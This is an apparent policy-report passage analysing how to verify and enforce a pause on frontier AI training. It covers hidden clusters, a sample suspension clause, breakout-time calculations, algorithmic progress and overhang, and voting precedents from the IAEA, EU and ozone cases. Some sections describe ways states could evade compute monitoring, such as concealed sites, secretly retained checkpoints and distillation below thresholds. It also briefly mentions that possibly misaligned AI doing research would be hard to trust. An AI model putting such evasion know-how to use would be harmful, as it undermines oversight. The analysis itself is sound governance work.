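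Baker and colleagues think this layer could eventually give the clearest view of what chips do, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and a competitor's comparable features in 2024. Designers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

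Adding a separate secure processor beside each chip could avoid the need to replace the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, but it would then have to be fitted to existing chips. Scher and colleagues expect robust security inside the chips themselves to take two to five years, so neither approach would be ready for a suspension that had to begin next week.

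### Clusters that nobody declared

All these methods apply only to chips that inspectors know about. A member could seal the disputed building and continue the work somewhere else, so the value of its suspension depends on how large a cluster it could hide.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site can be reliably detected if it has at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents and nobody is trying to hide it. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images. One program for finding data centres in such images recognised all those above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below. The disputed building, with 5,000 H100s, would draw only about five megawatts. If owners actively conceal their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

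Sales records provide another check. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the count the paper uses, researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. The 5,000 chips in the disputed building would be about 0.5% of those.

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Whistleblowers and interviews can also help, since builders, electricians and suppliers know about a data centre too. Even so, a board shouldn't treat a sealed building as proof that a country has stopped.

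### A sample clause

The following clause uses only methods that exist today or that have a fallback if they fail. It is written for a member with one disputed site and several declared ones.

> 1. From noon on the day after signature, the Member halts every training run by anyone under its jurisdiction or control at any site with more than 16 H100-equivalents, whether the chips are at home or rented abroad. Runs in progress stop at their last saved copy, which inspectors seal.
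> 2. A training run is any computation that changes an AI model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
> 3. At the disputed site, the Member disconnects all AI chips from power. Inspectors count and seal them, and no chip leaves the site.
> 4. At other sites, the Member may run and test finished models. It records all chip-hours and lets inspectors re-run any recorded work they choose.
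> 5. The Member installs no additional AI chips.
> 6. If a site's unexplained chip-hours since the suspension began could add up to 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed, the Member switches that site off until it has accounted for enough of them to bring the total below that threshold.
> 7. The suspension lasts at least 90 days, then continues until 30 days after the Member gives inspectors written notice of a restart. Seals and cameras stay in place until it ends.

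| Phrase | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "noon on the day after signature" | The member has little time to rush work through before the halt. |
| "halts" | This wording describes a voluntary act. A board that wanted a legal duty would write "shall halt". |
| "anyone under its jurisdiction or control" | A government can't pass the work to a company or its armed forces. |
| "at home or rented abroad" | Moving a run to another country's data centre would break the promise. |
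| "more than 16 H100-equivalents" | This is the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored clusters. |
| "Runs in progress stop" | Iran finished converting a 37-tonne batch of yellowcake during its second suspension. |
| "which inspectors seal" | The developer can't continue the run elsewhere from that copy. |
| "changes an AI model's parameters" | Nobody has to argue about the purpose of a run or the stage of training. |
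| "disconnects all AI chips from power" | Inspectors can check this without seeing any code. |
| "count and seal them, and no chip leaves" | The same chips can't restart in another building. |
| "run and test finished models" | Customers keep their services, and experts can examine a suspect model. |
| "any recorded work they choose" | The operator can't predict which parts of the record inspectors will repeat. |
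| "installs no additional AI chips" | The member can't use the pause to build a larger cluster. |
| "at 40 per cent of peak speed" | Both sides convert chip-hours into FLOP in the same way. |
| "30 days after the Member gives inspectors written notice" | The board can meet while the chips are still off. |

Paragraph 6 sets how much uncertainty the board will tolerate, since no measurement is exact. If five per cent of the time were unexplained, a site with 5,000 H100s would take about 116 days to reach the limit, so it could keep serving customers for the full 90 days. A site with 100,000 would reach it in less than six days. The owners of the largest data centres would therefore have to keep much better records or switch them off.

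Paragraph 1 also stops harmless training, such as work on a medical model. The board could list exemptions, as Scher and colleagues propose for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but inspectors would then have to confirm that each exempt run was what the member claimed.

The clause leaves out research and the use of AI systems to do it, because chip counts and power readings can't show whether a member has broken a limit on either. Members who wanted such limits would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check them. They should put the limits in a separate clause, so that a dispute about research doesn't give a member an excuse to unseal its chips.

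## What still advances during a twelve-month training pause

Suppose a member of a compute agreement halts its large training runs for a year, and inspectors confirm the halt. If the suspension covers only those runs, the member can still buy chips and improve its methods. When the year ends, it could train a forbidden model much faster than before.

### A breakout time of 29 days

The calculation behind Iran's breakout time also works for AI training, with FLOP in place of enrichment work and chips in place of centrifuges.

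A member with 100,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. This assumes that each chip reaches 40 per cent of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives the cluster 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The cluster is less than one per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, which had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, was about five times the size of the forbidden run.

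A cluster that large is hard to hide, so a member that wanted to break out would probably do it openly, breaking the seals, starting the run and hoping to finish before anyone could stop it.

If chip capacity grows by a factor of c during the pause and methods become m times as efficient, breakout time falls to 29 ÷ (c × m) days. The last column shows how long a pause could last before breakout takes less than six days.

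| During the pause | Chip capacity, per year | Efficiency of methods, per year | Breakout time after 12 months | Falls below 6 days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods frozen | × 1 | × 1 | 29 days | Never |
| Only chips grow | × 2.5 | × 1 | 12 days | 21 months |
| Only methods improve | × 1 | × 3 | 10 days | 17 months |
| Only methods improve, faster | × 1 | × 6 | 5 days | 11 months |
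| Both advance | × 2.5 | × 3 | 4 days | 9 months |
| Both advance, methods faster | × 2.5 | × 6 | 2 days | 7 months |

MIRI's draft treaty allows roughly six days for an explanation and access to the site, if its council approves the inspection at once. With a breakout time of 29 days, inspectors would arrive more than three weeks before the training run finished, and with 10 days, less than four days before. With four days, the run would finish before the accused party had to explain itself.

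The IAEA Board deferred a finding on Iran in November 2003 and made it 22 months later. In that time, the cluster could complete 23 such runs one after another at its original speed. If chips kept improving by a factor of 2.5 a year and methods by a factor of 3, breakout would take about 17 hours by the end of that period. If only methods improved, it would take four days.

Freezing chips limits AI progress less than freezing centrifuges limits a bomb program, because better AI methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. Better centrifuges only speed up enrichment and don't change how much of it a bomb requires.

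### How fast chips accumulate

The growth rate of 2.5 comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which tracks the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. That total grew about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant.

Quarterly sales differ from a member's total stock, but other measures give similar growth rates. Compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of 18 November 2026. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers, the closest match to the cluster in the example, has grown 2.5 times a year since 2019. Epoch AI calculated that xAI's Colossus supercomputer could complete the two-week training run for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, in less than two hours.

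*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes this growth about equally to more chips and faster chips. Each year the leading machines had 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. A suspension that limited the number of chips but let owners replace old ones would stop only about half of the growth. If methods improved threefold over the year, replacing chips would shorten the breakout time at the end of it from ten days to six. A ban on additional chips should also cover replacements, or set its limit in H100-equivalents.

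A pause might also slow chip purchases without banning them, because investors pay for new data centres partly in the expectation of better models. But companies also need chips to serve their customers, and a pause on training would not restrict that.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers cannot measure the progress of methods directly, so they compare the compute used to train models with similar capabilities. The result includes gains from better training data as well as from better algorithms.

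The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of hundreds of language models, led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It found that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites that result alongside two other estimates of three to four times a year, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two to six times a year.

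The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. The paper then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Every model in a family used the same algorithms and data, so the larger models scored higher because of the extra compute. On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute.

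Among the most capable models from all developers, scores still rose by 0.297 a year after allowing for the growth in compute. Getting that increase from compute alone would require about six times as much compute each year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)), so methods became about six times as efficient each year.

The result depends heavily on the first number, the yearly rate of progress. Using one Llama family at a time, Ho and colleagues got central estimates of factors of 4, 5 and 20 a year, with a full range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

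Ho reviewed the evidence again in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and his best guess is about tenfold a year. He gives an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. With chips frozen, a year of progress would leave a breakout time of two weeks at the low end of that range and 14 hours at the high end.

Ho acknowledges the weaknesses of these estimates. His 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. Developers also tune models to do well on the tests, which makes progress look faster. On the other hand, the estimates largely miss improvements in training after the main run, where developers have recently made large gains.

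A board has to assume some rate of progress despite this uncertainty, and a fast one is safer. If it assumes sixfold progress and the true rate is threefold, its deadlines will be tighter than necessary. If it underestimates the rate, a member could finish a forbidden run before inspectors arrive.

### Would methods improve without large experiments?

All these rates come from years when developers could run ever larger experiments. A pause would stop the largest ones, and researchers disagree about how much that would slow progress.

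*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements that Meta and DeepSeek used in the main training runs of two leading open models, and estimates how much compute the original experiments took. Researchers could still have made about half of these improvements if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. MIRI's draft would let anyone use 16 H100s without monitoring.

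The list includes the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in less than two hours. A quarter of the improvements on the list took almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Developers can test those with a few training steps on many chips, so a suspension that limited only the FLOP in each run would allow the tests.

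Barnett's list probably understates the compute researchers needed, because it covers published successes but not the failed attempts before them or the later tests at larger scale. The compute used to develop new methods has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the draft treaty's upper limit for any training run. Barnett thinks a limit at that level might slow progress.

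*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. The researchers removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, far short of the factor of 22,000 in Ho's 2024 study.

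Gundlach and colleagues found much of the difference when they compared designs at larger sizes. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models got better, and they calculate that it reached about 350-fold at the scale of 2023. On this account, methods seemed to improve quickly largely because developers kept applying a few good ideas to bigger runs. At a very small scale, they think methods may have improved only about 20-fold in ten years, or 1.35 times a year. At that rate, a year's pause with chips frozen would leave a breakout time of about three weeks.

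One paper concludes that limits on compute "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress. Researchers would also find it harder to recognise good ideas, because the benefits of some appear only in large runs.

This conclusion is extrapolated from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Ho objects to extending the trend to runs 100,000 times larger. He also points out that AI capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

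Developers could keep improving their training data during a pause, so it matters how much progress comes from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, upgraded a small model's design and its training data separately. Their result could suggest that most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from data, although they call that reading naive. Finished models can also write training material for new ones, which would look like everyday use to an inspector.

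Distillation can save even more compute. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a small model kept 97 per cent of a larger one's capabilities using three per cent of the training compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) warns that distillation and better algorithms could let developers improve models while staying below a compute threshold. But distillation mainly brings a developer up to the level of an existing model. During a pause, it would help lagging countries more than the leader, which is part of what the American government fears.

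Barnett and Gundlach could both be right, because researchers using eight chips may find an idea that saves little compute until someone uses it on 100,000 chips. During a pause, a member could collect many such ideas without knowing which would work in a large run. This would make its breakout time harder for both the member and the board to estimate.

### When AI systems do the research

During a pause on large training runs, companies could still use finished models to do research. The models' abilities would stay about the same, but a company could run more copies of them. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than compute, so a company could assign much more AI labour to research without training anything.

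Whether this would speed up progress depends partly on how quickly research becomes harder. Economists and AI researchers express this with a number, r, defined so that doubling all the research effort so far makes methods 2ʳ times as efficient. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above one, because each improvement frees enough compute to produce the next one sooner, and the acceleration fades when r is below one. Published estimates of r include values both above and below one.

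Ho thinks the models behind these estimates have two opposite errors. They assume that methods have improved only threefold a year, which makes r too low, and they leave out the gains from larger training runs, which makes r too high. He leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would prevent an explosive acceleration. A pause would worsen that shortage by limiting the size of training runs.

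Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a lack of training data would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

Even so, Ho gives roughly a 15 per cent chance that fully automated research would make methods 100,000 times as efficient within a year. Training the forbidden model would then take only 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of what MIRI's draft allows without notice. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could do that in less than two days, so counting chips would no longer protect anyone.

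Ho estimates that this outcome is unlikely, but inspectors would find it hard to rule out. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) recommends that governments stop training before AI can automate research, because controlling the use of such systems would require monitoring even small clusters.

### What can be undone after a pause

If a pause fails or ends badly, the board might demand that the member give up what it gained, though only some of those gains would be reversible.

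| Gain during the pause | Reversible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in declared data centres | Yes | The owner disconnects them and inspectors check |
| Data centres under construction | Yes | Builders stop work, and satellites can confirm it |
| Chips smuggled or sold to many small owners | With difficulty | Inspectors must find them first |
| Published methods | No | Anyone may have a copy |
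| Secret methods and staff skills | No | People cannot unlearn them |
| Trained models | No | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |

Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, and thinks a restraint of more than a few months would need some limits on research. Scher and colleagues explain that if methods improve threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks by the same factor. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one chip after two and a half. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues consider wrong in any case.

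Progress can also come in sudden steps. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. Another improvement of that size during a pause would reduce the breakout time from 29 days to four, even with chips frozen, and the board might have no warning.

Models are even harder to control than methods. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers usually make many copies during training to spread the work over many chips and to save their progress. According to Barnett, proving that someone has deleted every copy is an unsolved problem. Running such a model takes only a few chips, although training it took tens of thousands.

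When a suspension interrupts a training run, inspectors can seal a saved copy of the partly trained model, but they can't prove it is the only one. If a member stopped a 29-day run when it was 90 per cent complete and secretly kept a copy, it would need only three more days to finish. Iran gained a similar head start when it converted its uranium to within one step of centrifuge feed during the talks. When the board estimates the breakout time, it should therefore account for how far each interrupted run had got.

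### Does a pause store up a later jump?

Opponents of a pause argue that it would only delay new models, which would then arrive all at once. Developers would keep buying chips and improving their methods during the pause, and use everything they had saved up when it ended. People in the field often call this stored capacity an "overhang".

The example makes the argument look strong. After a year in which chips and methods both advanced, a 29-day run on the larger cluster would perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produce a model that would take 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods. A developer that had never paused could start the same run on the same day, with the same chips and methods. In this simple calculation, the pause would only prevent the weaker models that would have come first, without delaying the final one.

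Those weaker models have some value for safety because researchers can study their faults before stronger systems appear, and governments can see what is coming. If capabilities jumped after the pause, everyone would have to deal with a year's improvement at once. The developer that had prepared best during the pause could also gain a sudden lead, so each side would have a reason to spend the year preparing.

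But the calculation assumes that the pause slows only training. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, methods would improve more slowly without large runs, and the jump would be smaller. Lower investment would slow improvements in chips too. Developers would also have no recent experience running larger clusters, so their first attempts might fail.

The size of the jump also depends on what the suspension covers. If chips were frozen but methods still improved threefold, the first run after the pause would be worth 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 7.5 × 10²⁶. If research stopped too, there would be no jump. This is a good reason for the suspension to cover chip purchases, which inspectors can count. It is also a reason to limit research, although inspectors would find those limits much harder to check.

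The members could also end the pause in stages. If they first allowed runs of 10²⁶ FLOP by today's methods and then doubled the limit every two months, adjusting it for better methods, developers would take about six months to reach the level they could otherwise have reached at once. Outside experts could test the models from each stage before the limit rose again. The stages would help only if the pause ended in an orderly way, because a member that had decided to break out would ignore them.

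Scher and colleagues would end the halt when certain conditions are met, rather than on a fixed date. They suggest waiting until researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI. Critics can reply that the overhang would keep growing during the wait.

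Opponents have a good case against a one-year pause that covers only training and ends all at once, but a weaker one against a pause that also freezes chips and ends gradually. Either pause would still give the world a year without more capable models, and the value of that year depends on how people use it.

### What a year could gain

Safety researchers could spend the year studying finished models, provided the suspension allows people to run them. A year would probably be too short. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might not be enough, though it could reduce the risk substantially.

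Some people hope that AI systems could do much of this safety research, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems could solve the problem quickly, or that anyone could be confident in work from systems that might be misaligned. An AI system that can do safety research can probably also look for more efficient training methods, and inspectors would have trouble telling the two uses apart from outside.

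The prospects for verification are better. A year should be long enough to try detecting training from power use in working data centres, and long enough for governments to finish registering the chips they already have. Secure features built into chips would probably take longer.

Barnett recommends other steps that would slow the loss of control at little cost. Governments could require that new chips work only if they report their location. They could encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, which would keep the hardware in large data centres that inspectors can find. They could also restrict exports of chip-making equipment to countries that are unlikely to accept inspections.

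Negotiators would benefit from the time too, but might need more than a year. Iran and the six powers took 20 months to turn their interim freeze into the 2015 deal. In the example, with methods improving threefold, the breakout time would fall below six days after nine months if the member kept adding chips, and after 17 months if it didn't. A chip freeze would therefore give negotiators eight more months, but talks as long as Iran's would still take three months too long.

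Countries outside the agreement would also keep advancing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

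## How voting rules and members' interests decide the outcome

A board that knows the breakout time is shrinking may still vote to wait, because a finding of breach would harm some members' interests more than others'. Two cases from outside arms control show this more clearly, because fear of a bomb was not a factor. In 2003 the European Union's finance ministers shelved proceedings against France and Germany over their budget deficits. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss a deadline to stop making ozone-depleting chemicals. The table lists both alongside the earlier cases.

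| Case | Who found the breach | Who decided | Voting rule | What was paused | What advanced | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | IAEA inspectors | IAEA Board on the finding, the United States on the freeze | Simple majority for the finding | Plutonium production, from 1994 | Enrichment | Freeze collapsed in 2002, bomb test in 2006 |
| Iran, 2003 | IAEA inspectors | IAEA Board | Simple majority | Enrichment | Uranium conversion | Finding after 22 months, enrichment resumed in 2006 |
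| Iran, 2015 deal | IAEA inspectors | Any party to the deal, then the Security Council | Sanctions returned unless nine members voted for relief and none vetoed it | Most enrichment | Advanced centrifuges, after 2019 | Sanctions returned in 2025, after the bombing |
| OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | None | Some training | Other research and a new model | OpenAI restarted when it chose |
| France and Germany, 2003 | European Commission | Finance ministers | Two thirds of weighted votes, without the accused | The proceedings | Public debt | Court annulled the deal in 2004, no fines |
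| Russia, 1995 | Russia itself | Members of the ozone treaty | Consensus, apart from Russia | Most exports | Production, until 2000 | Factories closed with foreign money |

The size of the required majority explains little by itself. Under the same rule, the IAEA Board ruled against North Korea within two months of the country's refusal to admit inspectors, but took 22 months to rule against Iran. North Korea had few supporters on the Board, while Russia, the three European governments and many developing countries each had a reason to spare Iran.

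Their motives were, respectively, trade with the accused, fear of escalation, and fear of being accused next. In a nuclear case, these motives are hard to separate from honest doubt about the evidence. The ministers of 2003 had much less room for such doubt because a budget deficit is a published number.

### Two deficits and a promise

Countries that share the euro agreed to keep their yearly government deficits below 3 per cent of GDP, because reckless borrowing by one can harm the rest. The rules belong to the Stability and Growth Pact, which the EU adopted mainly at Germany's urging, according to Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, watches the budgets and recommends each step. The Council, made up in these cases of the finance ministers, decides:

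1. It finds that a deficit is excessive and recommends a correction by a deadline.
2. If the country does not act effectively, it may record that failure.
3. It may then give notice, a binding order to cut the deficit by a set date.
4. If the country disobeys, it may demand a deposit without interest and impose fines.

The Council had taken the first step against both countries by June 2003. That autumn the Commission recommended the next two steps. Its proposal gave both countries until 2005, a year longer than before, but the second of these steps, a notice, would have put them one step from sanctions.

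On 25 November 2003 the ministers voted down the recommendations. They then adopted separate texts for France and Germany that welcomed each country's "public commitment" to bring its deficit below 3 per cent by 2005 and held the proceedings "in abeyance for the time being". The Council was ready to give notice if either country broke its commitment. It recommended slightly smaller cuts than the Commission had, at 0.8 per cent of GDP instead of 1 for France and 0.6 instead of 0.8 for Germany.

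The two sides agreed on the deadline and nearly agreed on the cuts, but they disagreed over whether the cuts would be an order or a promise. The next day, in Vienna, the IAEA Board made a similar choice about Iran.

### Who tipped the vote

A US diplomatic cable from December 2003, published by Scoop as *The EU Stability and Growth Pact*, lists how the governments voted. The table combines that list with the voting weights then in force to show how close the vote on the notice to France was. Only the other euro countries could vote on that notice.

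| Country | Votes | For the binding notice | For shelving the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10 | No | Yes |
| Italy | 10 | No | Yes |
| Spain | 8 | Yes | No |
| Belgium | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Greece | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | 5 | Yes | No |
| Portugal | 5 | No | Yes |
| Austria | 4 | Yes | No |
| Finland | 3 | Yes | No |
| Ireland | 3 | No | Yes |
| Luxembourg | 2 | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **60** | **30** | **40** |

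Each proposal needed 40 votes. The notice got 30, and the deal to shelve the case got 40. If Italy alone had changed sides, the notice would have passed and the deal would have failed.

Italy was also the country most likely to be accused next. Its finance minister, Giulio Tremonti, had said a few weeks earlier that countries should meet the pact's targets. The American diplomats expected Italy's deficit to stay around 3 per cent in 2004, and attributed his change of position to self-interest.

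Germany could not vote on its own case, but Germany and France could vote on each other's. German officials were privately annoyed with France, which they thought had treated the pact with disdain. A Commission official still expected Germany to support France for political reasons, and it did. Dutzler and Hable likewise blame the failed vote on mutual support between countries that were over the limit and countries that expected to be.

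Changing who could vote would have changed the result. With Germany barred from the French case, 50 votes would have remained and either proposal would have needed 34. Each would have had 30, so France would have received neither an order nor a deal. With Italy barred as well, the notice would have passed with 30 of the remaining 40 votes. This assumes that the other members would have voted the same way, which is uncertain for Belgium and Greece because they backed both proposals.

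Britain kept its own currency and had no vote on the notice, but it sided with France and Germany in the wider vote on whether they had acted effectively, RFE/RL reported. On another occasion, France and Germany backed Britain when Spain, Denmark and Belgium tried to censure its budget, according to The Independent.

The cable repeats what officials told American diplomats, and those officials had positions to defend. Germany also had a reasonable case for leniency. The Commission had accepted Germany's measures in May, and part of the later shortfall came from low inflation and revised statistics. These facts explain the ministers' leniency towards Germany better than their equal leniency towards France, which the Commission said had taken no effective action at all.

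### What the court could and could not repair

The Commission took the Council to court. In *Commission v Council* (2004), the European Court of Justice ruled separately on the failed votes and on the deal that followed them.

The judges would not annul the failed votes because, without the required majority, there was no decision to annul. The proceedings could lawfully stay on hold as long as the ministers could not agree.

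The deal was unlawful because the pact let the Council put proceedings on hold only if a country was complying with the Council's own recommendations. The ministers instead judged France and Germany by promises those governments had made, and gave up the power to issue an order for as long as the promises were kept. They also changed the earlier recommendations without a proposal from the Commission, and excluded countries that were entitled to vote on such a change.

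The bargain therefore restricted those judging the breach more than the party accused of it. A compute board could make the same mistake if it promised not to rule on a breach while the member kept its chips off, especially if the member wrote the definition of "off". The board would then have to show that the member had broken its promise to keep the chips off before it could rule on the original breach.

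The ruling did not provide the missing votes. *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* (King 2004) reported that the Commission had put off any new recommendation until the autumn and that the Council still seemed free to ignore one. The court had mentioned a lawsuit over the Council's failure to act as another remedy, but Dutzler and Hable doubted this would succeed, because under the treaty the Council "may" give notice. The Council closed both cases in 2007 without fining either country.

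### Penalties that stand unless a majority objects

After the debt crisis that began in 2009, the EU changed its voting rule so that a majority is needed to block a fine rather than to approve it. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011* (2011), once the Council finds that a euro country has not acted effectively, the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2 per cent of GDP. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within ten days. Snapback, the mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, used the same idea.

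Under the changed rule, opponents of a fine on France in 2003 would have needed 40 votes to stop it, but the countries that refused to support the notice had only 30. Seng and Biesenbender (2012) expected the change to strengthen the Commission substantially against countries that broke the rules.

But the regulation reversed the voting rule only for the last vote. The Council still had to find, by an ordinary majority, that the country had failed to act, and in 2003 that vote had failed too. The Commission could also recommend cancelling the fine.

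Portugal and Spain tested the new rule in 2016. On 12 July the Council found that Portugal had not taken effective action. The fine would have been about €359 million, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017). Six days later Portugal asked for it to be set at zero, citing its past spending cuts and promising more. The Council found no exceptional economic circumstances that would justify a reduction, but it cancelled the fine because of Portugal's earlier efforts and new commitments.

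The reversed vote, in which a proposal stands unless a majority objects, helped Spain and Portugal. The Commission had proposed cancelling their fines, so governments that wanted to impose them would have needed a majority, as Agence Europe's *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal* explained, and there was no real support for that. This kind of rule gives power to whoever writes the proposal, and makes leniency hard to overturn when that body prefers it.

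Sacher (2021) concluded in *Avoiding the Inappropriate* that the stricter rules had not produced sanctions because the Commission did not consider punishment appropriate and deliberately stopped short of using its full powers. The reform had removed one political obstacle, the need for a majority, but the Commission still had to act first, and its reluctance was another obstacle. The director-general of a compute body could hesitate for the same reasons, particularly if the accused member paid much of the body's budget.

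SUERF's *Solving the enforcement dilemma of the EU fiscal rules* argues against the view that sanctions on EU governments are nearly impossible, calling it appealing but risky. In 2015 the Council fined Spain about €19 million because a Spanish region had misreported its deficit. False figures are easier to condemn than a large deficit, since no government wants to defend them. A compute board might also find it easier to punish a member for a false chip register than for a prohibited training run.

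The EU has since made the penalty smaller. A euro country now faces a fine of up to 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months until it acts, and ten of the 27 members had open cases in July 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Excessive deficit procedure*. More than a third of the governments that judge these cases were therefore facing one themselves.

In June 2026 the Commission saw no reason to move nine countries to the next stage. They included France, where it saw a risk that spending would grow by 1.4 per cent that year instead of the agreed 1.2, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*. LaPresse's *EU Italy remains under excessive deficit procedure* (2026) reported that Italy's spending had grown faster than recommended in 2025 but was only marginally above the limits over two years. Such small deviations may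 not deserve punishment, and they don't show whether the EU would impose the new fine on a large member for a serious breach.

### Help or penalties

Scholars of international law have argued for decades about whether penalties matter much. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former US defence official, argued that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or the time a country needs to change its economy. They concluded that, because sanctions are costly and rarely available, a treaty body should rely on open reporting, persuasion and practical help.

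In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom agreed that states keep most treaties, but argued that this is often because the treaties require little that the states would not have done anyway. They defined a treaty's "depth" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise do. A deeper treaty makes cheating more rewarding, so it needs stronger penalties. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave under a deep one.

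Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues see merit in both views. Many treaties without strong enforcement have high compliance, and some states break rules because of domestic politics or technical problems. But other states break them on purpose, and a norm may erode if no one responds to repeated breaches.

Russia's breach of the ozone rules is a useful test because the treaty's members responded with both help and pressure. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the start of 1996, with a few exceptions. In May 1995 Russia warned that it would miss the deadline and asked for more time. Its economy had collapsed after the end of the Soviet Union, and its factories could not afford to convert.

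A committee of ten member countries examined the case. In December 1995 the full membership declined to grant a simple extension. It recorded the expected breach, supported international funding on condition that Russia reported its progress, and allowed Russia to export CFCs only to a few former Soviet states. Russia objected, but the other members went ahead. The World Bank and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, then helped pay for the phase-out. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, five years late.

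Chayes and Chayes could argue that Russia reported itself, lacked money more than willingness, and complied once it had funding. Downs and his colleagues could reply that the funding came with conditions and that the export limits made continued production less profitable. Russia received the funding and faced this pressure at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated in this case.

Russia's case does show that a board can record a breach and still help the violator. The board made its finding before Russia made its promise, so members never had to give up the finding to get the promise. The delay was also tolerable because Russia's factories became no harder to close, although they did extra damage to the ozone layer for five years.

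A limit on frontier AI training would require much more of governments and companies than the phase-out of CFCs did. They would have to give up something they badly want, and it has no available substitute, as CFCs did. Help would suit a member that lacks the staff to register its chips or cannot control a company on its territory, but it would do little about a government that had decided to train a forbidden model.

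### When delay strengthens the accused

The extra years did not strengthen Russia's bargaining position, but when delay does strengthen one side, a deal may fail even if both sides want it.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why two states may fight even when a lasting deal would leave both better off. Suppose one state is growing stronger. It can sincerely offer generous terms today, but nothing obliges it to keep them once it is strong enough to demand better ones. The weakening state knows this and may prefer to fight now. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can arise even when nobody lies.

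*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power can make a bargain break down. Roughly, this happens if one side's position improves by more than the two sides together would lose by fighting.

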